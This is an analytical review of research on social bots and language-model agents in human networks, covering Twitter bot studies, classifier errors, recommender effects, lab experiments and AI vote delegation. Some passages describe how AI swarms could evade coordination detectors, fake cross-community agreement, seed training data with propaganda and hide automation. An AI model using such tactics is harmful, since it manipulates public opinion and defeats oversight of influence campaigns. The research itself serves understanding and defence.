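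Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, found a similar pattern in 3.6 million tweets about the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017. They classed nearly a third of the 523,000 users as bots. To measure position, they kept only links where one user had both retweeted another and replied to or mentioned them, which left a core of about 12,000 users. They then calculated each user's PageRank, the probability that a random walk along these links is at that user. On average, people's PageRank was 1.8 times that of bots.

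Yet the bots, which were at the edge of the network, directed their activity at its centre, and the users who received the most attention from people also tended to receive the most from bots. This match disappeared when the researchers rewired the network at random while keeping each user's number of links, so it was not just a result of some users having more links.

In the pro-independence camp, only bots posted the hashtags linking the vote with fighting, shame and police violence. Stella and colleagues did not measure how many people read these posts or what they thought afterwards.

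### Verified accounts had more reach

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied about 630,000 users from the Catalan referendum and about 880,000 who had posted about France's Yellow Vest protests in late 2018. They measured centrality by the number of retweets an account received. Accounts that Twitter had verified made up less than 1% of the total but received far more retweets each than bots or ordinary people, even after adjusting for how many followers they had and how often they retweeted others. Bots received only slightly more retweets than ordinary people.

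Both studies cover the same referendum and involved De Domenico, but one found people well ahead of bots and the other found bots slightly ahead of people. This is most likely because they compare bots with different groups of people. Most of the 630,000 users probably received few or no retweets, which lowers the human average, whereas the core of 12,000 contains only users with strong ties.

The verified group consists of accounts that Twitter had verified and the classifier flagged as automated, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. Some of the most central accounts in the data may therefore also have run on software, but openly and with an existing audience.

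Averages per account also don't show each group's total activity. Verified accounts attracted only a small share of all retweets because there were so few of them. Bots made up about four in ten accounts, and they produced more content and interacted with more people. González-Bailón and De Domenico checked whether this activity had made obscure news outlets more prominent. Outlets that were more prominent on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but also more people, and the link with bots disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of all retweeters. Twitter itself had limited reach, since only 26% of internet users in France and 31% in Spain visited it in the months of the protests.

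### How detection errors affect both findings

All these results depend on telling bots from people, and estimates of the number of bots differ widely. Twitter has put them at about 5% of accounts, while academic estimates go up to about 15%, according to *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023). In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) had people label about 1,700 accounts from six political events. The researchers chose very active accounts to increase the chance of finding bots, but the labellers identified only 147, or 9%. The Catalan studies, which used automatic classifiers, put the share of bots at a third and four tenths. Classification errors probably explain part of the gap, though bots do also gather around controversies.

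The classifier that Stella and colleagues used caught 99% of the bots in its test data, but it also labelled 12% of the people as bots. They report that 92% of the accounts it flagged really were bots. These figures fit together only if about 58% of the test accounts were bots. Where bots are rarer, the same error rates give a much worse result:

| True share of bots | Share of accounts flagged | People among the flagged accounts |
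|---|---|---|
| 58% | 62% | 8% |
| 25% | 34% | 27% |
| 10% | 21% | 52% |
| 5% | 16% | 70% |
| 0% | 12% | 100% |

If these rates held for the referendum, the true share of bots would have been about a quarter instead of a third. The errors matter more in the core network, where the classifier flagged 18% of users in the pro-independence camp and 12% in the other, because it would also flag 12% of a group with no bots. The error rates may have been lower on the Catalan accounts, and the team did check samples by hand, but the evidence that bots were active in both camps is weak.

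People misclassified as bots can distort the results in two ways. If they are ordinary users, they make bots and people look more alike, and the real bots would be even further from the centre than the factor of 1.8 suggests. But a classifier is more likely to flag people who behave mechanically, such as a devoted supporter who retweets all day, and researchers then attribute these people's amplification to bots. Shao and colleagues tested whether Botometer simply gave busier accounts higher scores and concluded that it didn't.

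Missed bots distort the results in the other direction. A bot that passes for a person well enough to fool a classifier may also attract more followers. Its retweets would then be counted as human, and every study of this kind would underestimate the position of bots in the network. González-Bailón and De Domenico's main comparison is partly protected because verification badges are visible and don't have to be inferred, but a bot that fooled the classifier would still be missing from their bot category.

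### Routes to an audience

A bot without followers can still reach a hub by replying to or mentioning it. The message travels further only if the hub passes it on. Shao and colleagues describe this as what the bots' operators hope for, but did not measure whether it happens. The averaging model is another reason for caution, because in it a hub that hears from many people gives each of them little weight.

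In the Catalan data, 19% of all interactions went from bots to people, and about three quarters of those were retweets. A retweet spreads the hub's own message to more readers rather than giving the hub new information, so it increases the hub's influence. This suits an operator who already agrees with a prominent person and so doesn't need to persuade them.

Bots can also act in groups. *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) found groups of bots that each retweeted several human accounts from the same political camp. The largest group supported right-wing accounts, and two right-wing party leaders had an unusually high proportion of bots among their retweeters, while other accounts nearly as prominent had fewer. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of a Chilean referendum, found few bots under strict criteria, but some communities in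 the retweet network were mostly bots and attracted many links. Bots opposing a new constitution clustered together, whereas those in favour were scattered among ordinary accounts.

The effect of amplification seems to depend on the network's structure. In *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026), raising amplification from low to high increased the peak share of simulated accounts caught up in a false story from 55% to 83% in clustered networks with no countermeasures. The effect was smallest in networks dominated by hubs, where the story spread widely even with low amplification. Amplification can therefore partly make up for a poor network position by carrying a message across boundaries between clusters that would otherwise stop it.

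*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that bots attract fewer friends and followers than people do, and that 19% of interactions went from bots to people but only 3% from people to bots. But a bot can change who follows whom without a large following of its own. In a November 2011 experiment reported in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014), a bot suggested new contacts to users of a social network. Of the 361 users who made at least one new connection in the next 36 hours, 52% took up its suggestion. This figure leaves out users who made no connection, so the success rate among all the users the bot contacted was lower. Tailored suggestions worked at least twice as well as random ones. The site's administrators suspended the bot's account soon afterwards.

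### Influence through a recommender

Platforms choose most of what people see by predicting what they will engage with. Platforms base these predictions on records of past behaviour, including the behaviour of bots, so a bot could affect what people see without contacting them.

Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, simulated this with 100 agents, each with a private opinion between 0 and 1 and a noisier public version of it. A recommender learned from the agents' public behaviour and ranked other members' opinions for each agent by how likely that agent was to engage with them. An agent that engaged with an opinion shifted its own. The researchers ran every simulation twice from the same random starting point, once with a single bot and once without, so any difference came from the bot.

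That one bot moved the group's average opinion. Nearly all agents became more extreme, including those with little or no direct contact with it. The effect was larger when the bot's opinion was further from the group's average.

A single bot can change what a recommender shows everyone through its activity rather than its links. Suppose 99 people each see 100 extreme posts and engage with 20 of them. A recommender that pools their records estimates a 20% engagement rate for extreme posts. If a bot also sees 100 of these posts and engages with every one, the estimate rises only to 20.8%. If the bot is ten times as active, engaging with all 1,000 extreme posts it sees, the estimate rises to 27%, and the recommender shows everyone more extreme posts.

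The simulation shows that the route is possible but doesn't measure how important it is. The agents were more likely to engage with extreme opinions because the researchers built that preference in. One bot made up 1% of the simulated population, while the same share of a platform with 100 million users would take a million accounts. A commercial recommender may also give less weight to accounts that behave like bots.

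### Two models in which bots need no large audience

Ross and colleagues (2019) modelled the spiral of silence, a theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority. Their silence makes their opinion look even rarer, so more of those who share it stop speaking, while bots keep posting. The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a network of 1,000 virtual participants, split evenly between two opinions, in which a small number of bots was enough to shift the balance of opinion. Ross and colleagues found that bots making up 2–4% of the network could tip the outcome in two out of three cases when opinion was highly polarised. The result also depended on the bots' positions in the network and how dense it was.

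The even split matters a great deal. In a simpler version, everybody can see everybody, and people speak only while their side makes up at least half of the opinions on display. With 500 people on each side, a few bots can push the other side below half and silence all of it. If the bots' side starts with 450 people against 550, it needs more than 100 bots, or about 9% of all accounts. A few per cent of bots can therefore decide which half of a divided group appears to be the majority, but this does not mean that they can silence a clear majority. Nobody in the model changes their mind either, so the silenced half could still express its opinion in a secret ballot.

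In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) try to explain why bots' content seemed to spread fast in the Twitter studies even though the bots had few links to people. They propose that bots may succeed because their direct influence is weak. In their model, each agent holds several beliefs and sits on a ring, linked to its nearest neighbours. When one agent passes a belief to another, the probability that the other adopts it equals the proportion of beliefs they already share, so agents are influenced more by those who resemble them.

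Suppose Ann and Ben agree on three beliefs out of five, and Ann also hears from a bot. If the bot changes Ann's mind about one of the shared beliefs, she and Ben still agree on two of the five, so Ben has a 40% chance of adopting the new belief when Ann passes it on. Once he does, they agree on three again, and Ann can pass on the next one. But if a very active bot changes all five of Ann's beliefs before she talks to Ben, they have nothing in common, so he adopts nothing from her and the bot can't reach other people through her.

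Keijzer and Mäs found that very active bots could even end up with fewer of their direct contacts sharing their belief than less active bots would. Someone who adopts a bot's belief while their friends don't will keep hearing the old belief from those friends and may return to it.

This reverses the usual advantage of hubs because trust can change here, whereas it was fixed in the averaging model and in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues. On a real platform, whether hubs have an advantage probably depends on the subject. People may drop a friend who takes up a conspiracy theory, but they are unlikely to drop one for using a new name for a meeting room. The ring also has no human hubs, so the model tests how many links a bot should have but provides little evidence about whether it should target well-connected people.

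### From exposure to opinions and votes

Researchers have looked for effects on opinions and votes in only a few operations, one of which is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Pescetelli and colleagues describe another study in which the people who interacted most with such accounts already held strong views on the same side, so exposure was concentrated among those whose views had the least room to change.

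Studies that find no effect are weaker evidence than they look. Keijzer and Mäs point out that one of the studies that measured opinions directly included only 12 users linked to the agency's accounts and took place a year after the election. These studies also typically compare people who saw the content with people who didn't. If bots change what a recommender shows everyone, both groups shift together and the comparison shows no effect.

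Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues modeled how bots might affect opinion in several political discussions. They mapped who followed or retweeted whom, treated bots as stubborn agents (ones whose opinions never change), and calculated where opinions would settle with and without them. In the model, a limited number of bots shifted opinion noticeably in some networks and made little difference in others, depending on how active they were and whom they were connected to. But the calculation assumes that people take bots' opinions into account, which is disputed.

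Bots might also affect whether people can act together. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) followed 632 online communities during the Black Lives Matter protests. Where bots and people had denser contact, ties among the people tended to become sparser. Bot contact alone explained about 3% of the variation, and the relationship weakened after controlling for community size and activity. The bots weren't assigned at random, so operators may have picked communities whose ties were already weakening.

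Random assignment solves that problem, and Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used it on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest forums. A control group received nothing. The other users received a symbolic award worth a dollar, either from an account that looked human or from one that was openly a bot. Each award came with one of four short messages, which praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including the control group, there were nine conditions of about 270 users each.

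The awards did not make people more active. Over the next 12 hours, users who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. A randomly chosen lottery winner has about a 45% chance of showing a larger increase in number of posts than a randomly chosen control user, where 50% would mean no effect. The only significant gain over the control group was in votes on later posts by users whom a "human" had praised for moral integrity, for which the equivalent figure is about 54%.

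Both effects are small and could be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected values. Correcting for the comparisons of eight kinds of award with the control group on a single outcome alone would require a p value of about 0.006, and the strongest of these results does not meet that threshold.

The clearest difference was that recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human, especially after specific praise. Both kinds of account were automated, so the difference came from the label. An operator who hides the automation can therefore have private conversations that an openly labelled bot mostly cannot. The experiment used fixed messages and did not vary network position or measure political opinions. The team considered adding comments written by GPT-4 but found them too generic to pass as human, a problem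 that newer models are much less likely to have.

### What swarms of language-model agents could add

Schroeder and colleagues think the Russian campaign shows how much such operations were limited by human labour, which was expensive and slow and restricted how many messages an operator could try. They expect AI swarms to loosen those limits for most of the routes above. Detectors for coordinated accounts usually look for suspiciously similar behaviour, so agents that vary their language and posting times could amplify each other with less risk of detection. An agent that stays in a community for months can earn followers as a person does. Agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the best response.

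Swarms might also fake agreement by planting the same claim in communities that otherwise disagree, so that it appears to have support on both sides. Earlier bots could repeat a slogan in two places, but a language model can rephrase the claim in each community's own terms. This would resemble a majority illusion, in which a view appears to have majority support but doesn't.

Bots can also gain reach without followers or social networks. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of web domains with few human visitors. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training data for language models. If the articles' claims end up in a model, its users may hear them from an assistant they trust.

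Posting in large volumes could also work against the operators. If AI posts flood a platform, its ranking system and its users may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would strengthen the verified accounts that González-Bailón and De Domenico already found at the centre of the network, and reduce the reach of new accounts of every kind.

Most of this is still a forecast. Schroeder also led *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 paper that found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The paper predicts that people and AI will work together first. People would supply judgement, local knowledge and access to established accounts, and models would supply volume and translation. In one state-backed campaign it cites, the operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected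 no loss of credibility. Neither result shows how many people read the articles or changed their minds.

The paper also explains how a campaign could influence places where few people would see it. Only 36% of people in the Africa region of the United Nations telecommunication agency used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose views others hear on the radio or in person. If these people mistake a wave of artificial posts for public opinion, they may repeat it to audiences that no bot could reach, and by then nothing in the message shows where it came from.

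## Experiments that put AI agents into human groups

On a social platform, researchers can only estimate who saw a bot's posts and what would have happened without them. In a laboratory game, they decide who sees whom, so they can put the same bot at the centre of one group and at the edge of another. Few experiments that mix people with AI agents do this. Most vary something else, such as which links people keep, the share of bots in the group or whether people know about the bots. Their results show that a few agents can change what a group does, but they are mostly not evidence about network position. Even the voter game, which used bots to create an influence gap, did not compare bots at hubs with bots elsewhere.

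### Moving the same bots between centre and edge

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) directly tested the effect of network position with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 members. Each network had a few hubs and many members with only two or three links.

The members played a colouring game. Each chose green, orange or purple, could switch at any time and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. Timetabling is a similar problem, because classes that share a room need different hours. Players earned a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes. No player preferred one colour to another, so there were no opposing sides.

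In 30 of the games, all 20 members were people. In most of the others, three bots replaced the people at the three best-connected positions, the three least connected or three random ones. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the colour that was rarest among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a random colour 10% or 30% of the time. The human players did not know that bots were present.

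The table shows how many of the 20 games in each condition with bots the groups solved, and the median time, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds. Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 12 solved, 171 s | 17 solved, 103 s | 10 solved, 298 s |
| Fewest links | 10 solved, 267 s | 13 solved, 159 s | 14 solved, 71 s |
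| Random places | 9 solved, 300 s | 11 solved, 269 s | 10 solved, 297 s |

Only groups with central bots that made 10% of their choices at random did significantly better than groups of people alone (P = 0.015). They solved 85% of games with a median time of 103.1 seconds, compared with 67% and 232.4 seconds for people alone.

### Why a little randomness helps

A group can get stuck even when every member makes the best choice available. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives an example with two colours and six members. Two members in the middle are neighbours, and each has two more neighbours of its own. Suppose both middle members are green and the four outer ones are orange. Each middle member has the same colour as one neighbour, which is a conflict, but it would have two conflicts if it switched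 to orange. The outer members have no conflicts, so nobody has a reason to change colour and the conflict in the middle never ends.

This is a local minimum, a state that no single change can improve although a better one exists. If one of the middle members picks orange at random, it clashes with its two outer neighbours. They then switch to green, which solves the network. When all six start with random colours and always make the best local choice, they get stuck in 24% of cases.

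Too much randomness keeps breaking up good solutions. In the 2017 experiment, central bots that never chose at random reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time shortened the unresolvable conflicts but caused more conflicts overall. Bots that did so 10% of the time improved both measures. The best amount also depends on the network. In simulations by Jones, Pauls and Fu using only artificial agents, some randomness helped when members had two links on average but hindered them when they had twenty.

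Local minima alone don't explain why the bots' position would matter. In the six-member example, a noisy member in any of the six positions can free the group if it sometimes chooses at random even when it has no conflict, as the bots did.

A better explanation may be the bots' effect on other people. When central bots chose at random 10% of the time, well-connected people also made more choices that looked wrong locally, while people at the edge made fewer. Unresolvable conflicts became shorter throughout the network, even between people with no link to a bot. A bot with only two links can start such a chain of effects through fewer people. Despite this benefit, people were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots made more random choices.

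Shirado and Christakis also tested groups in which three central members kept fixed colours that matched a known solution. These groups solved 18 of 20 games, about as well as those with the noisy bots (P = 0.675 for the difference in time). Fixed central members can therefore help a group when their colours match a solution. But when simulations fixed the three central members at random colours, 62% of the networks became impossible to solve.

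### How strong the evidence for position is

One significant result in nine comparisons is modest evidence. Even if bots had no effect anywhere, nine independent tests would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 37% of the time. A simple correction for nine tests would require a P value below 0.006. However, the researchers had first tested, and rejected, the hypothesis that all the conditions were equal (P = 0.024). They also accounted for the difficulty of each network, which had from 6 to 13,824 solutions. The noisy central bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

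The evidence that bots work better at the centre than at the edge is weaker than the headline result, which compares central bots with no bots. Across all three levels of randomness, groups solved 39 of 60 games with central bots and 37 of 60 with bots at the edge. At 10% randomness, they solved 17 and 13 of 20 games respectively, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Groups with edge bots that made 30% of their choices at random had the shortest median time in the experiment, 71 seconds, although six of those groups never found a solution.

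In a statistical model of all the games with bots, central position and 10% randomness worked especially well together (P = 0.02). Position therefore probably matters in this game, but only for a bot with the right amount of randomness. The experiment can't show whether a central bot could push a group toward its operator's preferred outcome, because everyone wanted the same thing.

These bots never spoke, and no experiment seems to have put a language model at a hub among people yet. In July 2026, Hemmatian and colleagues proposed such an experiment, which would replace a person with an AI in the same network position. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025), a simulation study, also lists the placement of artificial agents as a question for future research.

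### Bots that change who is linked to whom

An agent in a poor network position can still be influential if it can change other people's links. Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, with groups of 16 people who played a cooperation game for 30 rounds. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave every neighbour 10 cents, or defect, which cost nothing and gave nothing. Everyone does well if all cooperate, but each player earns more by defecting.

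After each round, a few randomly chosen players could add or cut a link, knowing whether the other person had just cooperated. In some groups, each person also had a link to one bot, which offered them extra chances to add or cut links. People were free to refuse, and the bots could not change links between people on their own. All the bots in the table cooperated in every round and differed only in what they offered. Each row is the average of eight groups.

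| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Adding or cutting a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Adding a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payments explain why the last two rows differ so much. A cooperator with four neighbours, two of whom also cooperate, pays 20 cents and receives 20. Cutting a link to a defector saves 5 cents and loses nothing, so the cooperator then comes out ahead. Introducing people to cooperators was less helpful because the bots did this for defectors too. Each new link let a defector collect 10 cents a round from a cooperator who got nothing back.

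The groups whose bots offered to cut links to defectors started with the least cooperation, so part of their rise of 19 percentage points may be a return to the average. The difference in final cooperation is stronger evidence, since groups with the same number of bots and the same rate of offers ended at 79% under one rule and 32% under another. Much of the gain over groups without bots may have come from having more chances to change links, since random offers kept cooperation at 68%. Bots that cooperated without offering any links, or that copied their neighbour's last choice, did not stop the decline.

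The bots had these effects with only one link each. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five links, about as many as an average person. It looked for cooperators, offered them the chance to drop any defecting neighbours, and introduced them to other cooperators only once all their neighbours were cooperating. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot (P < 0.001), even though the bot moved to the edge of the network in later rounds. By then, more than half of its offers were introductions. Introductions had been harmful when bots offered them to everyone from the start, but they worked once the defectors were isolated.

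Hemmatian and colleagues cite a later study by McKee and colleagues, in which an AI planner trained by trial and error also raised cooperation among people by changing the links between them. Network position wasn't the experimental variable in any of these link experiments, so they are closer to evidence about systems that recommend contacts.

### When people choose whether to follow a bot

Language models can also compete for links when people choose whom to follow. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, ran an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, read three responses to it and rated it again. They then saw six responses and chose to follow three of the people or bots behind them. They did this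 three times, each time with a new statement on the same topic.

Participants read three responses before revising their rating. In the control condition, people wrote all three. In the treatment condition, a personal bot built on GPT-4o-mini wrote one of them. The bot always gave the correct verdict and backed it with news reports, in a style that a model predicted the participant would like. On the five-point scale, participants with a bot moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth, compared with 0.10 for those without one. The paper's table of these averages swaps the two labels, but its text makes clear that participants with a bot moved more.

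The bot supplied a third of the responses each person read at that stage, just as the agent does in the residents' association. But every participant had a separate bot, so no bot was a hub, and the researchers did not vary the bots' positions. However, all the bots gave the same verdict, so their combined effect was similar to that of a single agent writing to everyone. They also had the right answer in advance. The study had no condition in which a person supplied the same answer and sources, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the AI and how much from good evidence.

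In the treatment condition, 70.2% of participants followed their bot at least once, and 54.4% of these followed it in all three rounds. Someone who picked three of the six responses at random each round would follow the bot half the time and would have an 87.5% chance of following it at least once in three rounds, so the 70.2% figure alone doesn't show that the bot had influence. Together, the two figures imply that participants followed the bot in 49% to 60% of all rounds.

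Participants were unusually consistent in whether they followed the bot. About 38% followed it in every round, compared with the 12.5% expected from blind choices, and 30% never followed it. The design encouraged some of this consistency, because people stayed connected to anyone they followed until they unfollowed them. Proma and colleagues found no significant difference between how often people followed the bot and how often people in the control condition followed the most accurate person available (p = 0.118), so the bot may have appealed to people mainly because it was accurate.

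The experiment also seemed to show that people with a bot chose human contacts whose views were closer to the bot's. On a scale from 0 (completely accurate) to 4, the contacts they followed scored 1.55 on average, compared with 2.02 in the control condition. To keep the bot from lowering the average, the researchers dropped the most accurate contact each person followed. This makes the comparison uneven, because it removes the bot and keeps both human contacts for someone following the bot, but removes the most accurate of three people for someone in the control condition.

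Suppose the three people available score 0, 2 and 4. Someone in the control condition who follows all three gets an average of 3 after the best is removed. Someone who follows the bot and a random two of the three gets 2 on average, despite choosing no better. If views were spread evenly across the scale and everybody followed people at random, this would produce a gap of about 0.3, compared with the 0.46 that Proma and colleagues reported. The comparison could therefore greatly exaggerate the bot's effect, though the bot may well steer people toward like-minded contacts.

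### Changing the share of agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026), Chen and colleagues removed network position as a factor by pairing members at random in every round. All 24 members of a group looked at the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each described it in one sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a similarity score that determined their pay. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how similar all the descriptions had become.

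| Share of agents | People in the group | Final agreement compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | +4.3% |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while larger numbers made agreement harder until the agents became a clear majority. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they appeared to move toward the people's way of describing the figure, though with only three agents this could be chance. At 33.3% and above, people moved toward the agents' way of describing it significantly more than the agents moved toward theirs.

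The agents' main advantage was that they all ran on the same model. Their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's, so they began with a nearly shared vocabulary. As long as each agent kept describing the figure the same way, people repeatedly encountered similar wording from different partners. Groups ended up describing something like a sitting rabbit when people led, but listed triangles and squares when agents led.

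In the group with 33.3% agents, the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary was 60.7%. This measure is based on who used each lasting word in the first three rounds after it appeared, adjusted for the number of people and agents. An equal contribution per head would be 50%, so agents used these words about one and a half times as much per head as people did. The agents contributed less to the ideas behind the words, about 36% on the same scale. In the group with 75% agents, their contribution to the ideas was 100%.

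A separate analysis of who moved toward whom after each exchange showed no significant difference in influence between individual agents and individual people. This fits the idea that the agents were influential as a group. Their advantage was closer to one of numbers than of position, although agents that share a starting vocabulary have more influence than an equal number of people who start with different ideas.

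Chen and colleagues also varied how persistent the agents were, keeping their share at 33.3%. Agents told to stick to their own wording reduced final agreement on a common description by another 9.6%, but their influence on ideas (what the group's descriptions meant) more than doubled relative to their influence on words. Agents told to imitate their partners made no significant difference to agreement and had relatively less influence on ideas.

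All these figures come from a single group per condition. The study's significance tests compare members within these groups, who influenced one another for 40 rounds, so the tests can't show whether another group with the same share of agents would behave the same way. Agreement also depended on the model, and with a smaller one at the same 33.3% share, it was as high as in the group with 75% agents. The three phases are therefore a plausible pattern to test again, but the study doesn't establish the exact percentages at which they begin.

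### Mixed groups on a grid

Two experiments put people and agents on a grid of 25 positions, where each member sees only the positions next to it. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert and colleagues asked participants whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Participants saw statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would be most likely to accept, and revised it. A new participant took over each position in each of the eight rounds, so the experiment tracked how statements changed as they passed between people, not how any one person's opinion changed.

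The group that was half people and half Grok agents ended up the least divided. Polarisation, measured as the variance of final opinions, was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.45 for people alone and an average of 0.36 for agents alone. The researchers ran the mixed and human groups only once each. They ran the agents-only group 21 times, and the reported margin of error implies that individual runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3. If groups with people vary as much, the 0.25 difference between the mixed and human groups could easily be chance. The researchers call the results preliminary.

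*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) used a similar grid for storytelling, with 879 people and GPT-4o agents over 25 rounds. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, the mixed groups' stories stayed diverse the longest and eventually became more varied than those of agent-only groups, which had started with more variety. Mixing seemed to encourage agreement in the earlier experiment and variety in this one, perhaps because the earlier one asked for a statement that the group would accept, while this one asked participants to add their own details and ideas. Neither experiment compared agents in different network positions, and a grid has no hubs where agents could be placed.

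### Whether it matters that people know

Shirado and Christakis repeated their most successful colouring condition with another 340 people, this time labelling the bots. Groups typically took 153 seconds to finish with labels and 103 without, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.435). Twenty games of each version are too few to rule out a slowdown of that size. In the cooperation game, bots that offered to cut links to defectors still worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

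Both games gave people little reason to resist. Everyone in the colouring game benefits from a solution, and a chance to drop a defector is useful whoever offers it. People may be more wary when a bot is trying to influence what they think or say. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues knew only that agents might be present. When they looked back at some of their exchanges, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they believed an AI had written it. Among the six people in the group with 75% agents, this reluctance reversed, but they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with 12.5% agents did.

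In the election experiment, 51% of people with a bot reported feeling that they were interacting with bots, compared with 22% of those without one. The bots were still persuasive overall. Neither experiment randomly assigned who suspected an AI. People may have decided that a description came from an AI because they disliked it, and those who noticed the election bot may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

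Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, avoided this problem by randomly telling participants that their partner was a bot or a person. In two experiments with 4,171 people, each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with this partner, which was always a program that followed one of four fixed strategies. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour. Participants then played with a new partner, who was a real person.

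In the first experiment, the bot label cut the odds of cooperating by about two thirds. Someone who would cooperate with a person 70% of the time would cooperate with a supposed bot about 45% of the time. The effect carried over to the new partner. Having played with a supposed bot earlier cut the odds of cooperating by about half, even after accounting for the participant's behavior in the first ten rounds.

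Participants were also more cooperative with the next person if the program they first played with had reciprocated their cooperation than if it had acted at random. This was true whether they believed the program was a bot or a person, so a bot that reciprocates may make up for some of the harm caused by labelling it a bot.

Harrell and Traeger studied pairs, so they could not test what happens when one bot deals with many people who also deal with each other. If the same spillover occurs in networks, an openly labelled bot at a hub could make people less cooperative with one another even if they ignore all its recommendations. Hiding the fact that it is a bot might avoid this, but it would also prevent people from deciding how much weight to give a bot.

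## AI as delegate, summariser or mediator in formal decisions

In most of these experiments, people could ignore a bot they distrusted, but formal rules can take that choice away. If the residents' association lets members hand their votes to the AI agent, those votes count even if other residents distrust it. If the rules require the agent to write the text that everyone votes on, everyone who takes part has to read it.

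### How links of trust become votes

In liquid democracy, each member either votes directly or delegates their vote to someone else, who can pass it on. Suppose the agent no longer has a vote of its own. Two of the nine residents, Ana and Ben, delegate to it. Carla delegates to Ben because he is an engineer, and Dev delegates to Carla because they are friends. The agent now casts four votes, although only two people chose it, and Dev may not know that software is voting for him.

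Suppose an AI agent votes on behalf of four of nine residents who are choosing between the lift and the roof. The other five cast their own votes, and five votes win. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts the combinations of other people's votes in which a given voter decides the outcome. The five residents can vote in 32 different ways. If none of them votes for the lift, the agent's four votes aren't enough for it to win, and if all five do, it wins without the agent. In the other 30 cases (94%), the agent decides the outcome.

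A resident who votes directly faces the agent and four other people, whose votes can again combine in 32 ways. That resident decides the outcome only if exactly four of the other votes are for the lift. This happens in 2 of the 32 combinations (6%), one where only the agent votes for it and one where only the four people do. If everyone's power is scaled to add up to 100%, the agent has 75% and each of the five residents has 5%, although the agent holds only 44% of the votes.

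If nobody had delegated, each of the nine residents would have decided the result in 27% of cases. The five who kept their votes lost most of that power because the other four delegated theirs.

These figures assume that people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either option. If the five residents agree in advance to vote together, the agent has no power. A shared leaning can also greatly reduce a delegate's power, even if voters don't coordinate. In a group with 1,001 votes, a delegate holding 101 of them decides more than 99.9% of cases if the other 900 voters are equally likely to vote yes or no. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes instead, the delegate decides under 1% of cases, because the others almost always have a majority without it.

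### What powerful delegates did in practice

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) compared this theory with voting data from the German Pirate Party, whose members voted on proposals through a platform called LiquidFeedback. Members could delegate their vote on all issues, one policy area or a single issue, and could take it back at any time. The data cover 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013.

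The Banzhaf index underestimated how often delegates with many votes could decide a result. Proposals typically needed two thirds of the vote, and members approved about 70% of the proposals they voted on, so many results were close to the threshold. The most accurate predictions came from an index that allowed for members sharing an opinion on each proposal, with a general leaning toward yes.

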